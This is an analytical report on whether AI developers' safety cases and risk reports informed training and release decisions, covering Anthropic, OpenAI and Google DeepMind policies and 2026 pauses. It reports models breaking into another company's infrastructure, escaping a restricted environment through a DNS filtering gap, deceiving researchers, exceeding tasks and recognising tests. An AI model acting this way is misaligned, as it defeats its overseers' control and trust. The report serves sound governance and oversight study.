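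Finally, a reader can check whether the developer reopens the case when new evidence appears. A developer that wrote the case to win approval has little reason to reopen it once approval is granted. The expiry condition in Buhl and colleagues' sketch guards against this, and they also want developers to track whether a case's claims hold up after release. For example, if one claim is that the model refuses a certain proportion of harmful requests, the developer should measure the actual proportion. The Council similarly required an agency to supplement its statement after substantial changes to the project or significant new information.

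Bowen and colleagues criticised safety cases on the understanding that a developer can stop testing once it has presented one compelling case. Feakins and colleagues reply that evaluation of a safety-critical system never stops at release, and that this is among the most basic principles of safety engineering. Both descriptions could be accurate if Bowen and colleagues are describing how people sometimes use safety cases and Feakins and colleagues are describing how people ought to use them.

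A safety case's revision history doesn't by itself show whether the case informed a decision. A company can update the date every six months without changing the argument, or respond to every new failure by adding a paragraph on why the conclusion still holds, without ever changing the decision. A case may also stay the same because nothing relevant has happened.

Haddon-Cave opened his 2017 speech with a story about a convent school where a nun left a note by a bowl of apples, telling pupils to take only one because God was watching. A pupil then left a note by the cookies, telling the others to take as many as they liked because God was busy with the apples. Companies that know which checks outsiders make will take care to pass them, so each test deserves weight roughly in proportion to how hard it is to fake. A company can easily add a date or name a decision in a safety case, but delaying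 a valuable product is expensive.

### What an approval is worth

An example with invented numbers helps explain why refusals matter so much. Suppose 90% of the models that developers propose to release are safe. A reader who knows only this should be 90% confident that any one of them is safe.

A lenient review process might approve every safe model and 95% of the unsafe ones. If 900 out of 1,000 models are safe, it approves all 900 of those and 95 of the 100 unsafe ones. An approved model then has about a 90.5% chance of being safe (900 out of 995), so approval should raise a reader's confidence by only half a percentage point, from 90%.

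Given 900 safe models and 100 unsafe ones, a strict process that approves 90% of the safe models and 20% of the unsafe ones would approve 810 safe models and 20 unsafe ones. This cuts the chance that an approved model is unsafe from 10% to about 2.4%. The process would also refuse 90 safe models, more than half of the 170 it turns away, which any company would find painful.

How much a reader can learn from an approval depends on how much more likely a safe model is to pass than an unsafe one. A safe model is only about 1.05 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one under the lenient process, and 4.5 times as likely under the strict process. The quality of the writing doesn't affect this ratio, and both processes could produce excellent safety cases for the models they approve.

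An outsider can't observe these pass rates but may be able to see a record of decisions. The lenient process refuses 5 models in 1,000, so it has about a 90% chance of approving 20 models in a row (0.995^20). The strict process approves 83% of models, so its chance is about 2.4% (0.83^20). A reader who initially thought the two processes equally likely, and then saw 20 approvals in a row, should think the lenient one about 38 times as likely as the strict one. Five approvals in a row would be much weaker evidence, since the strict process produces them 39% of the time.

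| Invented review process | Safe models approved | Unsafe models approved | Confidence after approval | Chance of 20 approvals in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 100% | 95% | 90.5% | 90% |
| Strict | 90% | 20% | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Accurate | 100% | 20% | 97.8% | 19% |

The accurate process in the third row never refuses a safe model, so it refuses less often than the strict one, even though its approvals are slightly better evidence of safety. If 99% of the proposed models were safe instead of 90%, it would approve 20 in a row about 85% of the time. A developer with no refusals may have a weak review or safe models, and a reader can't tell which from the record alone.

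Real records are also incomplete, because a company has little reason to announce that it held a model back. If only one refusal in ten became public, the strict process would appear to have approved everything in 20 decisions about 71% of the time, against 99% for the lenient one. The evidence in favour of the lenient process would fall from 38 to 1 to about 1.4 to 1, which is very weak.

Redesign has much the same effect. If engineers learn in March that a model will fail its review, they may retrain it or add safeguards and submit a version in May that passes. The final record then contains only approvals, even though the review worked as intended. An outsider would need to know about the drafts and models that reviewers sent back to see this. The calculation also treats the 20 decisions as independent, but one company's models tend to share training methods and tests, so one mistaken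 assumption could lead reviewers to approve all of them.

A company could estimate how often its reviewers would approve a flawed safety case, without waiting for a dangerous model, by planting a serious error in some cases and counting how many they approve. Barrett and colleagues propose a similar exercise, which tests whether a decision-maker catches the logical flaw in a plausible piece of machine-written output. Outsiders would learn more from the share of flawed cases approved than from a long run of approvals.

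### Late cases that help and early cases that don't

A safety case written too late to inform one decision can still inform the next. If staff are already using a model internally, a case written at that point can't have informed the choice to let them, but it may still affect the public release. A team that writes up its reasoning a month after a release may discover that nobody tested a certain safeguard, and then test it before releasing the next model. That discovery may also give the company grounds to restrict the model it has already released. Such a case partly justifies the earlier decision and partly informs later ones, so a reader who compared its date only with the first decision would wrongly dismiss it.

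A safety case that comes just before release is too late to shape the choice of training data and methods, which is part of why Feakins and colleagues criticize the focus on deployment. Such a case can therefore inform the decision to release a model while only justifying how it was trained.

Even a safety case finished on time can be steered towards an answer. Its writers choose the scope, the experts and the tests. They know which conclusion their employer would prefer and may lean towards it without being told to. Letting decision-makers send a draft back for more work doesn't guarantee against this, because they can keep sending it back until it supports the conclusion they want. Comparing the drafts would show whether this happened. If the model, the safeguards or the terms of release changed between versions, the review was working, but if only the wording changed, somebody was editing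 the case to fit a decision.

Finally, a safety case can have no visible influence and still be honest and useful. An executive who is inclined to release a model, reads a careful case and finds nothing to worry about will go ahead. The case still influenced the decision, because a different case would have changed it. Engineers may also fix problems early because they know a review is coming, leaving it nothing to object to. In both situations, an outsider sees an approval without conditions, just as they would if the review were a rubber stamp.

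## Were the published cases written before or after the decisions they describe?

AI developers published six main safety cases, or documents close to them, between 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic wrote five of them and published all five after its staff had begun using the models they covered. The publication dates don't show when Anthropic wrote them, though, and it had evidently prepared one of the five by the day it released the model.

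Google DeepMind's case concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer doesn't share. Three of Anthropic's documents cover the overlapping risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative that make a later catastrophe more likely. The other two, the February and August Risk Reports, cover several kinds of risk.

Some of the dates come from Anthropic's documents and others from press coverage. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) shows that the Opus 4.6 report was out by 11 February, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the date of the August Risk Report and the period it covers. Cells are blank where neither kind of source gives a date.

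| Document | First internal use | Public release | Evidence cut-off | Publication | Decision it supports, in its own terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's scheming inability case, Gemini 2.5 Pro | | | | 2025 | Unclear to its outside reviewers |
| Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, Claude Opus 4 | Before release | May 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | None; a trial run |
| Anthropic's sabotage report, Claude Opus 4.6 | Before release | Early February 2026 | | By 11 February 2026 | None named; keeps a promise in the system card |
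| Anthropic's February Risk Report, all models | | | | February 2026 | Development and deployment "to date" |
| Anthropic's risk update, Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | Limited access, announced 7 April 2026 | | 7 April 2026 | None named |
| Anthropic's August Risk Report, all models including "Model 2" | | Not planned for Model 2 | 15 July 2026 | 14 August 2026 | Continued development, with Model 2 for internal use only |

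### How late the documents were

The pilot report on Claude Opus 4 came too late to affect that model's release. Anthropic (2025) stopped collecting evidence three months after the release and finalised the text on 26 October. It spent much of the time in between on reviews by an internal stress-testing team and by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. By then it had published system cards for two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and it judged that the report's argument covered neither. It had also seen signs that these newer models could recognise tests, which makes tests of their behaviour less trustworthy.

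Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 came much closer to the release. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it had already prepared the report and would publish it shortly after the launch. The report's wording fits this account, because Anthropic writes there that it believes the public and major governments "will" use the model. Executives could therefore have read a draft before deciding on the release, though the introduction doesn't mention that decision or who made it. The report can't have informed the decision to use the model internally, because it describes Opus 4.6 as already in wide use at the company for research, training, security and safeguards.

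Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published later in February, repeats the sentence about what the public will do, although its summary describes Opus 4.6 as commercially deployed and widely used. This trivial slip suggests that Anthropic carried the sabotage argument over from the earlier report instead of writing a new one for a new decision, though it makes sense to reuse a recent analysis of the same model.

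### What the companies said the documents were for

Google DeepMind's case appears in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), a research paper by Mary Phuong and colleagues. They tested whether models could get around oversight and whether the models understood their own situation well enough to scheme, and they showed how such results could support an inability argument. This contribution to method would be useful even if it never informed a release decision. The outside reviewers were understandably unsure whether the case had supported a release.

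Anthropic was more explicit about its pilot. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* "an output from a pilot exercise". Anthropic expected its policy to require such an argument one day, and wanted to discover the difficulties early, find gaps in its current precautions, and practise internal and external review. The report was "not currently load-bearing" under the policy because Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold at which Anthropic would have needed it.

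Bowman and colleagues chose "risk report" for their title because "safety case" might imply that the company had achieved some predetermined level of risk, while they were describing the risk as they found it. Haddon-Cave had wanted to rename military safety cases "Risk Cases" for much the same reason.

The pilot had no bearing on the release of Opus 4, but it probably had some influence on how Anthropic trained later models. Bowman and colleagues report that the drafting and the reviews led Anthropic to revise its account of how a model could cause harm, and supported changes to training that make a model's written reasoning easier to monitor. "Supported" is a fairly weak verb, though, and Anthropic may have wanted those changes anyway.

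The Opus 4.6 report had a more practical purpose. Anthropic's policy at the time set a capability threshold, AI R&D-4, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It was becoming hard to tell whether a model had crossed it, so after Opus 4.5 Anthropic promised to write a sabotage report that met the AI R&D-4 standard for every more capable frontier model, rather than depend on "difficult and subjective assessments" of capability. This was a good reason to write a safety case, because the company no longer gained anything under this part of the policy by concluding that a model fell just short of the threshold.

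The February Risk Report assesses four dangers: sabotage by AI models, automated research, known chemical and biological weapons, and novel ones. Anthropic rated the risk from the first three "very low", adding "but not negligible" for two of them, and the risk from the last "low" with substantial uncertainty. It then concluded that its development and deployment "to date" passed a societal cost-benefit test.

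That conclusion is about decisions already made. The benefits also come mostly from Anthropic's position as a leading AI company, which lets it prioritise beneficial uses, make safety practices practical and inform the world about AI. Those benefits would count equally for almost any model that kept the company at the frontier. So a model could fail the test only because of its risks, which Anthropic's own staff rate.

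Anthropic wrote that its Opus 4.6 report "argues" that the model poses no significant risk of sabotage. By April its wording was more neutral, and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) "examines whether" Mythos Preview poses such a risk. Anthropic rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and wrote that this standard of rigour would not be good enough for more capable models. The update covers the threat model, the evidence and an overall rating, but has no section on whether to release the model or keep using it. An executive could have used it to decide either question, but Anthropic doesn't say that one did.

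### Reviews before internal use

The published documents contain the least information about training and internal use, the first two of the four decisions in this reference's first section. However, in 2026 Anthropic began reviewing models before internal use, and it has described two such reviews.

The first concerned Mythos Preview. According to the model's system card, Anthropic made an early version available to staff on 24 February after an alignment review, a check for signs that the model might act against its developer's intentions. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes the review in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* as a new 24-hour process before wider use of the model as an agent inside the company. The review came before the decision, but Anthropic acknowledged that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later,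 during weeks of monitored internal use, and that long tasks on networked systems were hard to test in so short a time.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also took effect on 24 February. The February Risk Report was the first under that version, and in its public text Anthropic calls Opus 4.6 its most capable model. Six weeks later, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as significantly more capable than any model before it. The company may well have finished the report before staff received Mythos, and version 3.0 required coverage of an internal model only once Anthropic had determined that it could pose significant extra risk. Even so, the first scheduled account of the company's overall risk gave readers no analysis of Mythos, which was about to increase that risk.

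Readers have also disputed when the Mythos analysis was due. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* points out that Anthropic's policy called for a published discussion when it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model. Anthropic probably counted from the date it gave access to about 40 additional organisations, or from the announcement, but it had given its launch partners access weeks earlier. The dispute is over whether giving access to selected partners counts as public deployment. Anthropic's reading is defensible on the ordinary meaning of "public", but the rule's purpose favours the earlier date, because a capable model can do damage in a partner's systems whether or not the company has announced it.

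The second review concerned Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plan to release it but was not slowing development more broadly. The August Risk Report has a section on the review that took place before internal deployment. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, summarises it as follows:

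- The review was much shorter than one before a public release, which Anthropic put down to practical necessity.
- It consisted mostly of discussions among the main people involved.
- The evidence came mostly or entirely from older checkpoints, which are versions saved earlier in training.
- Staff first used Model 2 only in parts of the company with better controls.

Restricting the model to the better-controlled parts of the company is the best sign that the review affected what happened. The restriction is inconvenient for everyone else, and it addresses the weakness that nobody had yet watched this version at work. Relying on evidence from older checkpoints is harder to avoid, because a developer that waits for evidence on the final version must either delay using it or gather that evidence by using it. thezvi welcomed the review but thought that the main assessment should perhaps come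 before wide internal use, where the greatest danger may lie. That argument is stronger for Model 2, which will have no release review.

Outsiders have a description of the review, but its written output, if there was much, remains private. Discussion among key people can be a demanding test or a formality. Readers can't tell from the August report which it was, although the report contains more information than any outsider had about the internal use of Opus 4.

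The August report also shows how quickly a rating can go out of date. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the alignment risk rating in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from "low" to "very low", to match the detailed section. Seven weeks later, in the August report, it rated the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

### From an affirmative case to a scheduled report

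Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to writing something very like a safety case. Once a model passed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the company would prepare an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explaining how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. Version 2.0 of the policy, adopted in October 2024, also kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Together, these commitments implied that if Anthropic could not write a convincing case for a model past the threshold, it would have to pause until it could.

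Version 3.0 removed that implication. Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. Its earlier policy committed it to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic argues that if it paused while less careful companies continued, they would set the pace of development and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It concedes that this situation had not yet arisen but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

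The strong argument for safety remains as a recommendation to the whole industry. For models that could carry out sabotage, for example, Anthropic recommends that any frontier developer make a strong argument that the models won't do so in a way that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic expects to meet that standard itself but does not guarantee it. Its unconditional promise is to produce regular Risk Reports explaining whether, and if so why, the benefits justify the risks.

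Anthropic still makes some commitments to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. If it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model able to automate AI research, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and will delay if necessary. It will also delay to match its competitors if it has strong evidence that all of those with such models can make strong arguments too. Companies keep their most advanced work secret, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition applies. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic may consider pausing in other circumstances but doesn't commit it to doing so.

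Critics objected to the loss of the promise more than to the new reports. thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke commitments many people had relied on when making important decisions. The new policy also includes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. GovAI notes that Anthropic calls these goals "no hard commitments" but accepts that missing them would reflect poorly on the company. By 2 April Anthropic had reported achieving two of them.

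Anthropic has a serious collective action argument for continuing development, since a pause by one company might accomplish little. But that argument doesn't explain why the company couldn't still finish a written case before each important decision. A developer could decline to promise a pause and still promise that its executives would read the case, including its weaknesses, before approving a model. Version 3.0 changed both the consequence of a failed case and the timing of the document, and only the first change follows from the reasoning about competitors.

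The schedule of the Risk Reports also has some merit, because Anthropic publishes them whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. The old promise of an affirmative case applied only past a threshold, and Anthropic never determined that a model had crossed it, so the case might have remained hypothetical for a long time. Anthropic wrote only one report to that standard for a newly released model, and published it less than two weeks before version 3.0 replaced the policy. When Anthropic reviews its recent decisions on internal use in a Risk Report, it must consider whether new information makes those decisions look unreasonable.

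However, a calendar deadline does not require a report to come before any particular decision. Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 between the February and August reports. It can cover such gaps with separate analyses of individual models, as it did for Mythos Preview. Version 3.4 also lets a Risk Report describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication, to allow time for thorough work. The August report used all 30 days.

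### Who must approve what at Anthropic

In sections 3 and 4 of version 3.4, Anthropic states that it will not publish a Risk Report with each new model. If it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, which may appear in a system card. This rule covers publication at deployment, but it doesn't specify when the analysis must be complete or require the person approving the release to have read it.

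The approval rules partly fill this gap. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approves relevant development and deployment decisions "based on our risk assessments". This implies that an assessment exists, although the policy doesn't specify its form for an ordinary release. The steps for a Risk Report are more definite. Subject experts draft it, and outsiders with relevant expertise usually comment before it goes to the chief executive and the officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any resulting plans can go ahead.

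The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, normally hear about the decision afterwards, but both must approve the report if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk. Anthropic uses this term for the danger its models add to what other companies' models already create, as distinct from their absolute risk. The exception is sensible because "someone else would do it anyway" can justify nearly any release, and the executives who find that argument persuasive shouldn't be the only judges of it.

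Outside review comes later still. It is compulsory only when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers of the public version couldn't judge the conclusions. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so their published comments may arrive more than a month after the executives have decided. Anthropic hopes to finish the review before the board stage and may later require that.

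No report has yet triggered that requirement. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, models try to find the root causes of problems that the company's researchers once solved. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could replace its research staff. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, according to thezvi. The trust has been able to request a review at any time since version 3.2 but did not request one for the August report.

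The Responsible Scaling Officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it and oversees its implementation, so much depends on one person's judgment. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, including to an executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Roughly once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. It doesn't check substance, so on its own this review would resemble the paper-trail audits that Lord Cullen heard about on the railways.

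### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Both companies tie their documents to a release more directly than Anthropic now does, at least in their 2025 frameworks. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, staff write a Capabilities Report on whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability in a tracked area, such as biology or cybersecurity. If it has reached the "High" level, they also write a Safeguards Report on whether the protections are sufficient. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects it, with oversight from a board committee.

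OpenAI requires safeguards for a "High" model before release. It requires them during development at the more dangerous "Critical" level, so the written assessment should reach decision-makers before there is a finished product to sell. OpenAI's group only advises, so the company's leadership can go ahead against its advice. This is normal for a company, but it means that even excellent reports could have no effect on decisions.

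OpenAI also had a clause about competitors, adopted ten months before Anthropic's version 3.0. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own requirements, provided that it first confirmed that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledged that it was relaxing them, and kept its protections stronger than the competitor's. In response to the same worry, OpenAI kept its requirements and wrote down when it could loosen them, while Anthropic moved its strictest requirements into recommendations for everyone.

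Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses the term "safety case". The September 2025 version defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. When a model reaches one, staff develop safeguards and write a safety case showing that the safeguards reduce the risk to a manageable level. The company can release the model only after a governance body judges the case adequate. Google DeepMind also said it would extend these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its levels for advanced AI research.

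As written, Google DeepMind's procedure has the clearest sequence of the three, since the case comes first and a negative judgment would block the release. It is also the hardest to check, because the company doesn't commit to publishing the cases that go through it and has published only one scheming case, as research. Anthropic's rules are looser but have produced dated documents, so most of the evidence that its cases arrived late comes from Anthropic itself.

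## Have safety assessments stopped or changed a training run or a release?

Safety assessments have stopped or changed releases and training several times in 2026, but no public evidence shows that a written safety case was the deciding factor. Test results led OpenAI to cancel one model and Anthropic to restrict another. Both companies also paused training over the summer, mainly because their models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during tests.

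| Date in 2026 | What the company delayed, limited or stopped | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations | Tests of its hacking ability |
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses internal work on Astra that lacks stricter security | Cybersecurity tests and expert opinion |
| August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and holds back its largest planned run | A break-in by its own models, and the Astra results |
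| Summer | Anthropic pauses training of unreleased models for several weeks | Two incidents during security tests |
| September | OpenAI pauses training again | A model's escape from a restricted environment |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirms that it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment tests |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay to its next big training run and a pause in general releases | A decision to raise its own standard |

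The companies mostly say that "we" made these decisions. OpenAI's leadership and Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer probably made them, since they have the final say under their companies' policies, but outsiders can't see who argued for each pause or what they had read.

### Mythos Preview

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off the general market because it was so good at hacking, and instead gave about 50 organisations access. AllMind's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, a market-news summary, reports that the model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, 99% of them still unpatched. According to the summary, it also produced a working attack on the Firefox browser 72% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the previous model.

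By 26 March, Fortune (2026) had seen a leaked draft announcement in which Anthropic proposed giving organisations that defend against cyberattacks early access to the model, so that they would have a head start. Anthropic published its first risk documents on the model later, on 7 April, but these may have existed in draft by 26 March, so the dates are weak evidence of whether the risk assessment shaped the plan.

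The hacking tests are a much more likely reason for withholding Mythos from the public than the *Alignment Risk Update*, the closest thing to a safety case for this model. The restriction was about what hackers might do with the model, while the update is about whether Mythos might do harm on its own initiative. Anthropic rated that risk "very low", so the update alone gave little reason to withhold the model.

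The restriction applied to customers but not staff. In the update, Anthropic described heavy internal use of the model for coding, data generation and other agentic work. The company also had another model to sell. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April while admitting that it was less broadly capable than Mythos Preview.

After about two months, Anthropic replaced the restriction with a safeguard and released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on 9 June. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that this would also affect some legitimate scientific and security work. A company that had ignored its own tests would be unlikely to accept that drawback, so the assessment did change the product.

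### Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a broad goal alone. OpenAI had earlier rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High".

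OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It also began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, including during training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place, as the company's Preparedness Framework required.

OpenAI's framework constrained the company here, not a safety case. OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023, well before its models came near this threshold, so its commitment to respond predated Astra. It acted because it couldn't show that the model was below the threshold, which put the burden of proof where safety engineers would want it. The evidence was a few days of tests plus expert assessments, and OpenAI reached its conclusion the night before the announcement. The framework calls for a written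 Capabilities Report, and staff may have produced one, but that timetable left little time to write a long argument, review it and send it back for revision.

Seven weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. According to Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. It failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to press reports summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*. Those faults matter most when a model works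 unsupervised, and OpenAI had expected Astra to be much better at working without human help.

This case is the best evidence in the table that a safety assessment can block a model, because a refusal is far more likely to come from a strict review than from a lenient one. The cancellation hurt OpenAI less than it might have, though, because the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models the week before, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Outsiders also can't tell from the phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" where the bar was, or whether OpenAI had set it before seeing the results. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. The cancellation is consistent with that, but one case can't show how often the requirements delay or stop a release.

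### Pauses after incidents

In July, several OpenAI models broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters on any task that let them execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed these tasks one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI confirmed a wider slowdown and gave the break-in and the Astra results as its reasons (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to earn a reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while smaller runs produced evidence about the models' behaviour. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*,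 reported that the company also shifted resources towards safety.

As a condition for resuming, OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all tool-using tests for models at least as capable as Sol. It had previously monitored only the runs it considered riskiest. If a serious alarm sounds, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and a company that only wanted good publicity could have chosen a less demanding measure.

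But an incident, rather than an assessment, exposed these weaknesses. A safety case written before the tests should have included a claim, backed by evidence, that the models could not reach the open internet. Anyone who had seriously tried to support that claim might have found the problem before Hugging Face did.

OpenAI soon paused training again after an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The model got out through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. A kill switch also failed. If that environment was one of those OpenAI strengthened in August, whoever cleared it for use missed the gap.

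Anthropic's summer pause was similar. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute. The August Risk Report probably did not prompt this pause, because it covered evidence only up to 15 July. Anthropic has since built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a human.

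Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. Safety cases could help if developers wrote down before a training run which findings would stop it. Outsiders would then know when to expect a pause and could ask questions if it didn't come.

### The November delay

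Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. This was the company's latest delay, and it did not follow an incident. Its chief executive described the decision on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also proposed principles for AI legislation. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at that time. It mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights (the learned settings that a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment.

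Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that, separately from the training delay, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company might extend the pause if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

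Before pretraining there is no model to test, so Anthropic rightly asked whether the company was ready. But in his passage on the delay, Amodei mentions no written assessment and no measure of what would be good enough. Anthropic seems to have paused at its own discretion, as its policy allows, so it can also end the delay on its own judgement, and outsiders will have no published standard to compare that judgement with.

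Anthropic will also try out a waiting period. After training any model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei wants the law to require about 60 to 90 days. The 14-day wait is much longer than the 24-hour review that preceded wider internal use of Mythos Preview. It is long enough for someone to write a short safety case and for someone else to challenge it, although the waiting period doesn't require either.

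### Model 2 was not a refusal

The OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, wrongly gives danger as the reason Anthropic has not released "Model 2", a system in its August Risk Report.

Anthropic gave a different reason for not releasing Model 2. It told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of these. This is fairly believable, because companies have reasons to exaggerate their caution and Anthropic passed up a chance to claim credit for it. According to thezvi, the report also describes Model 2 as only "somewhat more capable" than Mythos 5, a much smaller improvement than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which would make it a less attractive product.

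Anthropic used Model 2 heavily internally. The company was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability. The assessment may have affected where staff could use the model at first, as the previous section described, but it didn't stop its public release.

### Releases that went ahead

In the best-known report of rushed testing, the Washington Post said in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a May launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. The tests were very unlikely to change the launch date, whatever their results.

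No report of that kind has emerged about GPT-6 Astra, but its timetable was tight. OpenAI raised the alarm about Astra on 7 August, and a significant number of Astra tasks were still paused on 18 August. By 11 September, GPT-6 Astra was on sale and so popular that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan for lack of computing power (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Five weeks may have been enough, because OpenAI had already begun strengthening its safeguards and had moved many people onto the problem. The launch date may also have set the length of the review.

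Anthropic prepared better for its release of Fable 5. It said that the US government, the AI Security Institute and other outsiders had spent thousands of hours attacking the models, and that none had found a universal jailbreak (Quartz, 2026). Within two days, though, Anthropic was changing its approach after users objected that it was quietly downgrading some of their requests (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Pressure like this can weaken or change a safeguard after release as well as before.

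Days after the launch, an export-control directive led to the shutdown of both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On the seventh day of the interruption, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #173* that he thought it slightly less likely than not to end by 1 July. He doubted that anyone could separate offensive from defensive requests as cleanly as critics wanted without broadly removing the model's ability to code. The halt came from outside Anthropic, after the company's own assessment had cleared the release, and it took the models away from people already using them.

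### Assessment, pressure or judgement

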